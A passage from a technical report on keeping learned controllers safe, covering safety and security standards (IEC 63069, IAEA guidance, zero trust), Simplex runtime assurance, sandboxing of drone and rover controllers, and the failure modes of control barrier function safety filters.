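The second sentence of the principle on protecting safety implementations reads, "Evaluations of safety functions should be based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures." Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, agrees that countermeasures should be effective but finds "a lot wrong" with assuming that they are when assessing safety. He had criticised drafts of the report for years and believed that none of his formal comments had reached the working group.

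Hunter bases his reply on the fact that nobody can measure how often attacks will cause failures. Nobody knows all the weaknesses in a networked interlocking, how capable its attackers are, or which new attacks will appear next year. When engineers cannot establish a probability of failure, he writes, they usually assume that failure is certain and rely on other protections. If they did this for security, they could not claim any reliability for a networked safety function. He therefore wants security specialists to reduce the risk and confirm that they have done so, after which safety engineers can assume that the countermeasures work.

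A small calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose hardware faults make a shutdown function fail on 1 demand in 2,000, which satisfies SIL 3, and let p be the chance that an attack has disabled it when the plant needs it. For small p,

probability of failure ≈ 0.0005 + p

With p = 0 the function stays at SIL 3. With p = 0.01 it falls to SIL 1. With p = 1 it offers no protection. No test or historical record can establish which value is right. Hunter's case for leaving p out of the SIL calculation is therefore convincing. (He gives the SIL 3 limit for an interlocking as 10⁻⁴. On the scale for functions that rarely act, that is the limit for SIL 4, but his argument does not depend on the figure.)

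But leaving p out of the sum doesn't mean treating it as zero everywhere else. Engineers can ask what happens if the countermeasures fail even when they don't know how likely that is. At the Saudi plant, they could have asked what would still limit the pressure if someone rewrote the shutdown logic. A spring-loaded relief valve would, because it has no software to rewrite. Hunter's rule of relying on other protections when a probability is unknown leads to the same kind of analysis, and on this point he is closer to Ladkin than the exchange suggests.

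The assumption that security is effective can also stop being true. Hunter acknowledges that newly discovered weaknesses limit how far anyone can trust countermeasures over time. A safety assessment may stay in use for years, but a countermeasure it relies on can become useless within a day. If engineers do assume effective security, they need to record which safety claims depend on which countermeasures, so that someone can reopen the affected claims when a countermeasure fails.

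Ladkin's other objection, in *IEC TR 63069* (2019), concerns conflicts between requirements. In an imagined airport with vending machines, an engineer responsible for availability wants the terminal open around the clock so that people can always use the machines, while a security engineer wants it open only when guards are on duty. Both requirements are reasonable, and neither engineer will discover the conflict working alone. Ladkin asks which standard obliges anyone to compare safety and security requirements and resolve the contradictions.

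He was arguing mainly against a proposal to completely separate safety and security analysis in the next edition of IEC 61508. But someone had also asked him whether IEC TR 63069 assumed that countermeasures never harm safety, and he answered that it ignored the point. That is too harsh on the version published four months later, which has the compatibility principle and a clause on trade-off analysis. But he is right about obligation, since a company can disregard anything in a technical report and still comply with both underlying standards.

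Inconsistent vocabulary also makes the standards harder to compare. Ladkin notes that the report's table of terms with multiple definitions lists 12 terms, but 6 of them have only one definition. He counts about 60 terms with more than one definition across IEC 61508 and IEC 62443, and for about half of them the differences are moderate or significant. The IEC warns that definitions can become inconsistent when people apply both sets of standards at once.

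The criticism continued at a safety conference in York in February 2020. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, called the idea of a security environment overly strong and the accompanying risk analysis incomplete. Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, described the report as a misleading guide to the security that safety-critical systems need. The security environment is useful for dividing up work, but it is dangerous for a safety engineer to treat "effective" as an established fact about the plant.

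### Nuclear plants have a rule for conflicts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) answers Ladkin's question more directly. Its guidance is not binding on governments, but the agency presents the "should" statements in its Nuclear Security Series as an international consensus. Its 2018 publication *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* advises that if safety and security conflict, the design features that ensure safety should be kept. The operator must then look for a compatible way to meet the security requirement, use other measures to reduce the risk, and justify the result with a risk analysis. The operator should not rely on staff procedures alone for long, and "the absence of a security solution should never be accepted".

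Under the guidance, a security measure should not impair a safety function, whether the measure is operating normally or abnormally. The operator should identify how each measure can fail and include those failures in the hazard analysis. A measure built into a control system should meet the same qualification level as that system, and a measure that is impractical to build in should run separately.

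Following the guidance would have exposed the weakness behind the CrowdStrike outage, because an operator would have to consider what happens if the security software crashes the computer and show that the safety function survives. To run such software on a reactor's protection computer, the operator would also have to qualify it to the same level as the reactor protection. It is hard to see how anyone could do that for a program that receives new detection rules so often.

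As alternatives, the IAEA suggests collecting logs and generating security alarms on a separate computer that monitors the control system, and running active scans only when the equipment is out of service. It warns that a badly designed virus detector inside a control system can add complexity, delay and new weaknesses. It is more favourable to allowlists, which let only verified programs run and could also make the safety function more reliable. An allowlist suits a reactor whose software rarely changes, but a learned controller that developers retrain every week would need a new entry each time, and a missed entry would stop it from starting.

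The guidance also ranks an unnoticed change to a control function as the worst effect of an attack, followed by strange behaviour that operators can see, and then outright failure. Triton's intruders were apparently working towards an unnoticed change, but caused a visible shutdown. The redundant processors were largely responsible for that outcome, although the IAEA points out that redundancy also gives attackers more targets. If every redundant processor runs the same security program, one bad update can stop all of them.

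IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) helps national regulators check whether operators identify interactions between safety and security, analyse how far the two conflict or reinforce each other, and choose solutions that satisfy both. The agency's reviews had found that regulators understood this oversight differently. The publication has less authority than the 2018 guidance because it presents expert opinion rather than a consensus of member states.

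The nuclear approach is expensive, and it depends on an operator with its own safety and security staff and a regulator that inspects them. A company with three delivery robots has no such staff or regulator, but it can still list how each security measure might fail and check whether the brakes still work in each case.

### Machinery divides the work among several companies

In factories, the work is often split among several companies: the supplier of a safety device, the machine's builder, the integrator that adds the machine to a production line, and the user. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) has an annex with examples of the information these companies exchange during design and use. The exchange matters because the user may install a firewall years after the builder tested the emergency stop, and only the builder may know which messages the stop needs.

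The document applies relevant parts of IEC 62443 to safety-related control systems, such as the controls that stop the rotating blade in the earlier example. It goes through the standard's seven groups of security requirements, from authentication to the availability of resources, and lists how each could affect a safety-related control system. A machine builder can use this list as a starting point for finding side effects. For authentication, the builder of the blade machine would check whether the brake can still receive the message that the cover is open after a certificate has expired.

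IEC TS 63074 mainly addresses malicious action that leaves a machine unable to operate safely. It does not cover accidental harm from a routine update, or physical tampering with wiring, components or protective devices. For example, if a worker tapes down the switch under a blade's cover to save time, the machine may run with the cover open. Builders need separate measures against this kind of tampering.

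### Revised safety standards and zero trust

The third edition of IEC 61508 was still a draft in October 2026, so the 2010 edition applies until the new one is published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and had given early 2026 for the voting draft. Publication in early 2027 looks optimistic, since the vote closes only in November.

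In 2019 Ladkin knew of two competing proposals for the new edition. His own turned two recommendations into requirements, both about considering security weaknesses during the hazard and risk analysis. It also added that security requirements had to address the weaknesses found and had to be fulfilled. The other proposal excluded security analysis from the standard. The scope that IEC has put to the vote is nearer to Ladkin's. It brings security into the hazard and risk analysis and describes protective measures as essential wherever an assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable security risk.

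A note in the draft's scope refers readers to IEC TR 63069 for coordination between safety and security, but notes in IEC standards are not requirements. Ladkin wanted an obligation to resolve contradictions, and judging by the scope alone, that would still depend on a voluntary document. IEC gives the document a stability date of 2026, when the committee must confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it.

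IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508 for the process industries, which include petrochemical plants like the one in Saudi Arabia. Its 2016 edition already requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system and a design that can withstand the risks it identifies. The 61508 Association lists both standards under the same IEC subcommittee but gives no publication date for a new edition of IEC 61511.

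US agencies are encouraging industrial operators to adopt zero trust, an approach in which no device or user is trusted just for being inside the network. On 29 April 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four departments and agencies, including the Department of Energy and the FBI, published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026), a summary for water utilities, describes the approach as continuous checks on access according to identity, context and risk. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that safety requirements and old equipment often limit how far operators can apply it.

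Zero trust is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's nuclear guidance, under which systems in the same zone can form a trusted area. A communication device inside the reactor protection zone therefore needs no additional security measures between itself and the protection components. Zero trust would replace that automatic trust with new checks. Each check could delay or block a shutdown, and would have to satisfy the limits in IEC 62443 that protect essential functions.

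The Saudi attack suggests that strict checks do the most good for the least risk at the workstation used to reprogram the safety controllers. The intruders came in through that workstation, and engineers rarely need to reprogram the controllers in an emergency. A plant can therefore require several proofs of identity and a turn of the key switch there without slowing a shutdown. The path from the pressure sensor to the valve also needs protection against forged readings, but a check on that path has to work within the time the safety function allows. If the check fails, the controller can treat the reading as missing and shut the equipment down, provided that the equipment is safe when it stops.

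## How is a learned controller kept separate from the layer that makes it safe?

A trusted component decides which of the learned controller's commands reach the equipment, and the standard design for this is the Simplex architecture. Engineers also use sandboxes to separate computing resources, so that the controller cannot crash the trusted component or take the processor time it needs. A system needs both kinds of separation, because the trusted component cannot check commands if its computer has stopped, however good its rule for judging them.

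### How Simplex judges a command

Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on running equipment without trusting it. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes Simplex's three components. The advanced controller, here the learned one, performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The fallback controller is simple enough for a proof that it can keep the equipment safe when starting from any state in a set called the recoverable region. The decision module chooses which controller's command the equipment receives.

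The recoverable region is usually smaller than the safe set described earlier, because it depends on what the fallback can do. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, but could still steer around it, is in the safe set. If the fallback can only brake, the car is outside the recoverable region.

In each control step:

1. The learned controller and the fallback each compute a command from the current state.
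2. The decision module predicts where the learned controller's command would leave the equipment at the end of the step.
3. If that state is in the recoverable region, the command passes.
4. If it is not, the equipment receives the fallback's command instead.

Every accepted command therefore ends in a state that the fallback can handle. The proof holds whatever the learned controller proposes, provided that the sensors and the prediction are accurate.

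*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can, and calls a state recoverable if the braking distance v²/(2a) is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The table applies this rule to the braking car from the first section, which is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². The obstacle is now 27.5 m ahead, and the decision module works in steps of 0.1 s.

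| Proposed command | Speed after the step | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 20.0 m/s | 25.50 m | 25.00 m | Accept |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 20.2 m/s | 25.49 m | 25.50 m | Reject |
| Hold speed for a second step | 20.0 m/s | 23.50 m | 25.00 m | Reject |

If the learned controller commands acceleration, the fallback brakes at once and the car stops 2.5 m short of the obstacle. If it commands constant speed, it keeps control for one more step before the fallback has to brake, and the car stops 0.5 m short. A decision module that checked only the present state would have allowed the acceleration, because the obstacle is 27.5 m away and the braking distance is 25 m. The car would have hit the obstacle, though only at about 0.45 m/s.

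The margins are thin because the rule assumes perfect brakes. If the brakes took 0.05 s to respond, the car would need another metre, and the module would also have to reject the first command to hold speed. Phan and colleagues add 0.2 m of clearance for their rover, and another centimetre for anything that sticks out between two sensors' lines of sight.

The recoverable region takes one line of algebra to find for a car on a straight road, but for most equipment finding it is the hardest part of the design. Maderbacher and colleagues note that many papers on Simplex assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule, and that without the verification there is no safety guarantee. Successful proofs often cover too small a region, so the fallback takes over unnecessarily. Their system enlarges the region during operation. Whenever the module rejects a command, the system tries to prove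 that the fallback could have handled the resulting state, and if the proof succeeds, it allows such commands in future.

Another approach derives the switching rule from a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that shows a system cannot cross from safe states into unsafe ones. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applies this to a neural controller running a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network. The microgrid kept the specified safety properties even when an attacker manipulated the controller's inputs, and the fallback took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

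### Giving control back to the network

In the original Simplex, the fallback kept control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. This is acceptable for a software trial but impractical for a delivery robot that meets an obstacle every few minutes. In newer designs, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module returns control to the advanced controller as part of normal operation.

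The condition for returning control to the learned controller must be stricter than the condition for taking it away, or the two controllers will swap control back and forth at the boundary. In the Neural Simplex design of Phan and colleagues, a rover moving at its full speed of 0.8 m/s counts as recoverable if it has 0.41 m of clear space. The network gets control back only when there is 0.81 m, which adds the 0.4 m the rover covers in five steps at full speed. For other equipment, the module that switches control simulates the network's next steps and returns control if none of them would trigger another takeover.

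Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the fallback is driving. The network keeps proposing commands, which the system simulates without carrying out, and training penalises any command that would have taken the system outside the recoverable region. In 10,000 simulated runs through a field of 12 obstacles, the fallback took over in 456. The researchers then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it reached its target in 865 runs and proposed an unrecoverable command in 100. After about 71,000 updates, it reached its target in 970 runs and proposed an unrecoverable command in 8, so it still needs the fallback. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

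In a side experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum. During training, the guardrail replaced every unrecoverable command with the fallback's command, and the replacement became the training example. When tested without the guardrail, these networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while networks that had been penalized for their own unrecoverable commands did so in none. The first group had never learned the consequences of their mistakes because the guardrail had hidden them. The experiment covered only one task and two training algorithms, but it suggests that a controller trained with a guardrail can become dependent on it, and would then be especially dangerous if the guardrail failed.

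The group's other case is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can take back an excessive dose, so the fallback can only switch the pump off. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, so the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs. After only 61 updates, the network proposed no unrecoverable commands in 1,000 test runs. But their definition of a recoverable state covers only low blood sugar, and switching off the pump does nothing to keep the patient below the upper limit of the target range.

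### Checking a plan instead of proving the fallback

Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, remove the need to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. Their decision module always holds a complete plan that it has already checked. For the car, this could be "brake at 8 m/s² to a standstill and stay there". At each step, the learned controller proposes the next command and the fallback adds the commands that would follow it. The module simulates this combined plan. If the plan stays safe to the end and afterwards, the module stores it in place of the old one and sends the learned controller's command to the equipment. Otherwise, the module carries out the next command of the stored plan.

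The safety proof is short: the system starts with a safe plan, and the module only ever replaces it with another safe plan, so it always has one. If the fallback returns nonsense or the check takes too long, the module keeps following its current plan. Engineers still have to trust the decision module, the model it uses for simulation and the first plan, but a first plan is much easier to find than a fallback that works from every state. For example, a robot that starts at rest can use standing still as its first plan.

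The first case study simulates robots that start on a circle and have to swap places across it without coming closer than 1.7 units to one another. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots arrived with a minimum separation of 1.724. This run was unusually successful, as an average of 8 per cent of robots reached their destinations over 20 repetitions with 12 robots. When one pair risked a collision, the module made every robot follow the stored plan, which sent them all out of the circle. They then turned back and met the same conflict again.

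Command blending improved this by having the module switch robots to the stored plan one at a time until the combined commands were safe. The table gives the average share of robots that arrived.

| Robots | All switch together | Command blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

The safety proof holds in both columns because the robots avoid collisions even when they never reach their destinations. In a warehouse, someone would soon switch off a guardrail with the middle column's results.

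In the second case study, simulated F-16 aircraft fly towards one another across a circle. The fallback consists of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and most analysis of that system has covered only two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15. In a four-aircraft case that the networks could handle alone, Black-Box Simplex changed the planned routes less than the networks did.

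The computation could be too slow for real flight. On a laptop, the simulation runs 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the aircraft choose new commands every 2 s. If the laptop simulates 15 aircraft one after another, 2 s of computing covers about 7 s of flight, but a 90-degree turn at the system's strongest turn rate takes 30 s. Without faster software, the module would often run out of time and follow its stored plan, and Sheikhi and colleagues concede that their design is unsuitable where this happens too often.

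### Sandboxes for drone controllers

All of this assumes the decision module keeps running. If it shares an operating system with the learned controller, an operating system crash can stop both, just as the crash caused by the CrowdStrike update stopped both security software and hospital applications. Engineers can avoid this by running the decision module on a second computer, but that adds weight and power consumption, which matters on a drone.

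A hypervisor divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A type-1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware and is small, so it offers attackers less to exploit than a full operating system. A container is a lighter alternative that restricts what a program can see and use. But all containers on a host share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose everything on the host.

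Researchers at the University of Illinois, including Sha, tried both on drones. *VirtualDrone*, by Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2017), combined Simplex with a protected environment that runs only the software essential for flight. According to the university's *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System*, the drone could keep flying after an attack shut down its main flight controller and return home after a suspicious change to its flight plan.

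*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) presented ContainerDrone. It ran a drone's complex flight controller in a container on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer with four processor cores, and reserved one core for it. The safety controller ran outside the container. The container had no direct access to sensors or motors. It received copies of the sensor readings over an internal network connection and sent motor commands back the same way. A monitor outside the container switched to the safety controller if commands stopped arriving or the drone's tilt and heading strayed too far from their targets.

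The container used almost no computing power. The Raspberry Pi's four cores were idle 98 per cent of the time on average, with or without the container, but only 82 per cent with a virtual machine instead. This comparison probably overstates the overhead of virtual machines in general, because the one Chen and colleagues chose emulated an older processor in software.

The researchers then attacked the drone in flight. When they killed the complex controller, the monitor detected the missing commands and the safety controller took over. When a program flooded the connection with messages, the drone began to fly in widening circles. Once its attitude error crossed the limit, the monitor cut the connection and the drone recovered. The tests took place indoors, with a motion-capture system supplying the drone's position. The researchers did not test attempts to break out of the container, which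 they assumed to be impossible.

### Two operating systems for neural networks

Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, designed a similar separation for neural networks. A hypervisor runs two domains. The untrusted domain runs Linux and the neural networks, and has the graphics processors, cameras and other high-performance sensors. The critical domain runs a real-time operating system, the fallback controller and the decision module, and only it can access the actuators. Only the hypervisor and the critical domain need certification, and the untrusted domain can crash without endangering the equipment.

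The design gives Linux the best sensors because their driver software often exists only for large operating systems. Simpler sensors are available to both domains. Several differently trained networks vote on each command, and an optional simulator runs ahead of the real equipment to predict problems. Biondi and colleagues expect the decision module to be the hardest part to build. They suggest a small neural network might be enough, since recognising a bad command may be much easier than computing a good one.

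Their paper was a proposal. Four of its five contributors helped build a simpler version, which Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested on a pendulum and a wheeled rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Both used CLARE, a hypervisor that assigns processor cores, memory and devices to each domain.

The pendulum stands upright on a rotating arm and falls over if the controller is slow. Linux and the neural network had three cores, and the critical domain had one. The decision module calculated an index that is 0 at perfect balance and reaches 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The module switched to the fallback at 1 and back to the network below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard enough that the network started losing control, the fallback restored its balance.

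This module checked the pendulum's present state, not its state after the next command. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting that next state, but they left the prediction out because the timing was tight. They argue that the true recoverable region is much larger than their estimate, and a late switch never caused a fall in their tests. Omitting the prediction is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but on the car it would let the acceleration through.

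A complete exchange between the domains, including the network's computation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms over 10,000 measurements. The control period was 4 ms, so the slowest exchange left 0.02 ms to spare, and a longer series of measurements might well contain a slower one. A late output would not topple the pendulum, because the module also switches to the fallback when the network's output is overdue, but it would cause a false intervention.

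The rover had more time because its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, delivered a new scan every 100 ms. Sending a small message to the other domain and back took no more than 10 microseconds in over 99 per cent of cases. As the rover approached an obstacle, the decision module limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the module ordered a stop within one 100 ms period.

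The researchers also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands from outside, up to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more, but the module slowed it near the walls and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision. They acknowledge that this is hardly a real cyberattack. It tested the speed limits, but they did not try to break out of the Linux domain or overload the shared hardware.

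The test also shows that the safety layer is not fully separate from the learned controller, because the design of its side zones relies partly on the controller's speed limit. The researchers made these zones smaller than the front ones because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a 2 m wide corridor. They considered this safe partly because the network never commands more than 1 m/s, but that limit is part of the untrusted controller, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover stayed safe at 2 m/s in the run they report, but its maximum speed is about 3 m/s, and the researchers validated only the front zones at close to that speed.

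### What leaks through the isolation

Two domains on one computer still share parts of it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that repeatedly read or wrote a large block of memory inside the container. The program ran on its own core and could not take processor time from the others, but all four cores use the same main memory. The drone drifted and crashed. Nothing else was running in the container, so the trusted safety controller was presumably flying the drone.

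The earlier timing example shows how this can happen. A control task needs 2 ms every 5 ms and a safety task needs 4 ms every 10 ms, which together take up 80 per cent of a core. Suppose each task spends half its time waiting for memory. If a program on another core makes those waits 50 per cent longer, the tasks need 2.5 ms and 5 ms. They then fill the core, and the safety task finishes exactly at its 10 ms deadline. If the waits double, the tasks need 120 per cent of the core, and the safety task falls further behind in every cycle.

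Chen and colleagues countered the attack with MemGuard, an addition to Linux that counts each core's memory accesses and, if a core exceeds its budget, pauses it until the next period. With MemGuard, the drone wobbled briefly and recovered. CLARE also reserves memory bandwidth, and it divides up the cache, a small, fast memory near the cores, so that one domain cannot push out the other's data. Like limits on processor time, these budgets can slow the learned controller when it has the most to compute.

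Accelerators, such as graphics processors, are harder to share. Many cannot interrupt a computation once it has started, so an urgent task may have to wait for a long one to finish. Biondi and colleagues avoid this conflict by leaving accelerators entirely to the untrusted domain, but then any neural network in the decision module has to run on an ordinary core. The 2025 experiments did not test this problem because their networks, with 769 parameters for the pendulum and about 10,700 for the rover, were small enough to run without an accelerator. Robot policies that work from images and verbal instructions are far larger.

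Everything on the board shares one power supply. If a heavy computation makes the voltage drop too far, both domains can restart together, and a hypervisor cannot prevent it. Heat can also affect both domains on processors that slow down to avoid overheating. Nesti and colleagues left power consumption for future work, so their results provide little evidence about these risks. A separate supply for the critical domain would prevent these shared restarts, but in practice that means a second board.

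A shared sensor can also undermine the separation. On the rover, the critical domain read the lidar and passed the distances to the network, so a faulty lidar or an attacker who corrupted its readings would have misled both controllers. Giving each domain its own sensors avoids this shared point of failure, but the fallback may then miss what only the camera can see. The rover's fallback did not use the camera, because lidar gives more reliable distances and needs no neural network to interpret them. Lidar is suitable for detecting cardboard boxes in a corridor, but it cannot tell whether a traffic light is red.

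### What a sandbox leaves unchecked

A sandbox limits only what a program can reach and does not check what its commands mean, so a dangerous command can leave through a permitted channel. ContainerDrone's complex controller was allowed to send a 29-byte motor command to one port 400 times a second. The sandbox could restrict the port and the rate, but a command for full thrust has the same length, port and timing as a command to hover. The rover's doubled speed commands likewise passed through the permitted channel without breaking any isolation rule.

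Only the decision module checks what a command would do, and only for the hazards in its rule. The car's rule compares braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. It would accept a command to stop in the middle lane of a motorway at night, because a stationary car has a braking distance of zero.

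## When does a safety filter or its fallback create new hazards?

A safety filter can replace a command with one that satisfies all the filter's rules but leaves the machine in a more dangerous situation, such as stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. This can result from the filter's mathematics or from engineers choosing the wrong manoeuvre as the safe one.

### Finding the nearest safe command

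Many filters use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive when the machine's state x is inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a robot approaching a wall, h could be the remaining distance. The filter must let h fall for the robot to approach the wall, but it limits how fast h may fall and tightens that limit as h shrinks.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, consider machines that move according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here u is the command, f describes how the state changes by itself, and g describes how commands affect it. The barrier condition is

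∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The gradient ∇h points in the direction of h's fastest increase. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. Designers often use α(h) = κh with a constant κ. The function h is a control barrier function only if at least one command satisfies the inequality in every safe state. With κ = 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 m/s from 2 m away, up to 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away, and not at all once it touches the wall.

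Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one nearest to u_des, the command that the learned controller wants:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. If u_des satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged.

A predictive safety filter searches several steps ahead for a sequence of commands that respects the machine's limits and ends in a state where the machine can stay safe. It keeps the first command as close as possible to the one the controller proposed. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) proves that if its version of the filter has a solution now, it will have one at every later step, provided that the model's errors stay within a known bound. With a predictive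 filter, engineers don't need a barrier function for the whole safe set, which is often hard to find, but they need more computing power. Predictions also become less reliable the further ahead they go, and Hobbs and colleagues give the same warning about filters that simulate a recovery manoeuvre.

### What the guarantee depends on

The filter's model has to match the machine. Suppose a filter for the car in the earlier examples assumes braking at 8 m/s², but the road is wet and the tyres manage only 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the filter brakes only when an obstacle is 25 m away, and the car hits it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

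The filter needs an up-to-date measurement of the state. If the position is 0.1 s old, the filter places the car 2 m farther from the obstacle than it is, which has the same effect as a 0.1 s delay in the brakes.

The actuators must be able to carry out the corrected command. If the quadratic program outputs a command for 12 m/s² of braking and the brakes can deliver only 8, the car no longer satisfies the inequality, even though the software solved the program correctly. Designers can add the actuator limits to the program as constraints, but this makes it more likely that no command satisfies all of them, and the guarantee requires a solution at every step.

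### A robot that stops behind a disc

Even when all these assumptions hold, a filter can leave a robot stuck. Take a robot in a plane whose velocity always equals the command u. It is at (−1, 0) and has to reach a goal at (3, 0), but a disc of radius 1 around the origin is in the way. The controller heads straight for the goal with u_des = goal − position = (4, 0). The barrier function is h(x) = ‖x‖² − 1, which is zero on the edge of the disc. The filter then works as follows:

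- The robot is touching the disc, so h = 0 and the right side of the inequality is 0.
- The gradient is ∇h = 2x = (−2, 0), which points away from the disc.
- The inequality becomes −2u₁ ≥ 0, where u₁ is the part of the command directed towards the goal. So u₁ cannot be positive.
- The nearest allowed command to (4, 0) is (0, 0).

The filter removes the whole command, so the robot stops. Its position is the same at the next step, so the filter removes the command again, and the robot stays there indefinitely without breaking a rule.

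*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition for such a deadlock. This robot must be on the edge of the obstacle, and the unfiltered command must point straight into the obstacle, so that u_des is a negative multiple of ∇h. Here (4, 0) = −2 · (−2, 0). The paper also shows that the stopping point does not depend on which valid h and α the designer chooses, so retuning them won't remove it. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, and a controller that would always reach its goal without the filter, it proves under mild conditions that the number of stopping points is odd, so there is always at least one.

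The stopping point in this example is unstable, so a small disturbance frees the robot. If the robot touches the disc one degree to the side of the line, the filter removes only the part of the command that points into the disc. The rest of the command moves the robot around the edge, and after about 1.7 s it can head straight for the goal. Ordinary sensor noise would usually be enough to free the robot this way.

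Reis and colleagues show that a stopping point can also attract the robot. In their example, the goal is at the origin and a disc of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). Their controller differs slightly from a nearest-command filter. It computes a small command that reduces a measure of distance from the goal, but reduces it by less when necessary to satisfy the barrier condition. The measure weights sideways error six times as heavily as vertical error. A robot that started at (4, 4), well clear of the disc, never reached the goal.

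The nearest-command filter has a similar trap. Suppose the controller commands (−6x₁, −x₂), so that it corrects sideways error six times as strongly. A robot touching the disc at an angle φ from its top then slides along the edge, away from the top, at a speed of

sin φ · (3 − 7.5 cos φ)

For any φ between zero and about 66 degrees, this is negative, so the robot slides back to the top and stays there. Noise doesn't free it, because the controller cancels every small sideways movement. The robot also has two unstable stopping points, about 66 degrees to either side of the top. This fits the result by Mestres and colleagues that unstable points always outnumber attracting ones by one.

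More complicated systems can fail in other ways. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional example in which the filtered system circles forever on the surface of an obstacle. They also prove that for any linear system with fewer independent inputs than states, some safe set contains starting points from which the state grows without limit under every controller. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions under which linear systems with barrier filters get stuck, diverge or reach their target.

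Reis and colleagues remove the trap by adding a constraint. As the robot nears the obstacle, the constraint rotates the measure of distance so that the command no longer points straight at the obstacle. In their simulations, every trajectory reached the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the stopping points for a broad class of systems and proposes another modified quadratic program.

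*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trains the controller with the filter in place. Before training, some trajectories converged to a point on the edge of a round obstacle. After training, all the trajectories shown reached the goal. For a linear controller and a round obstacle, no training can do better than an unstable stopping point.

These remedies give up part of what made filters attractive. The safety proof holds for any learned controller, but whether the robot gets stuck depends on both the controller and the filter, so engineers have to check for deadlocks again whenever they retrain the network. A robot stuck behind a pallet only wastes time, but one stuck on a level crossing is in danger even though it satisfies its barrier condition.

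### When no command is allowed

Two barrier conditions can conflict even if each is easy to satisfy alone. Suppose a robot in a narrow aisle has a wall 0.3 m ahead and a forklift 0.5 m behind, approaching at 1 m/s. Both barrier functions are distances, with κ = 1 per second. The robot must drive forward at 0.5 m/s or more to keep the gap to the forklift from closing too fast, but at 0.3 m/s or less to avoid approaching the wall too fast. No speed satisfies both conditions, so the quadratic program has no solution, but the robot still needs a command.

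When no allowed command exists, designers can let the program break a condition at a penalty, which always produces a command but loses the guarantee. They can also switch to a fallback. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), who work for a robotics company, define a fallback sequence in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. The robot tries to brake to a standstill, then to reverse to a state in which it had an allowed command, then to plan again with more candidates, and finally asks a person to take over by remote control.

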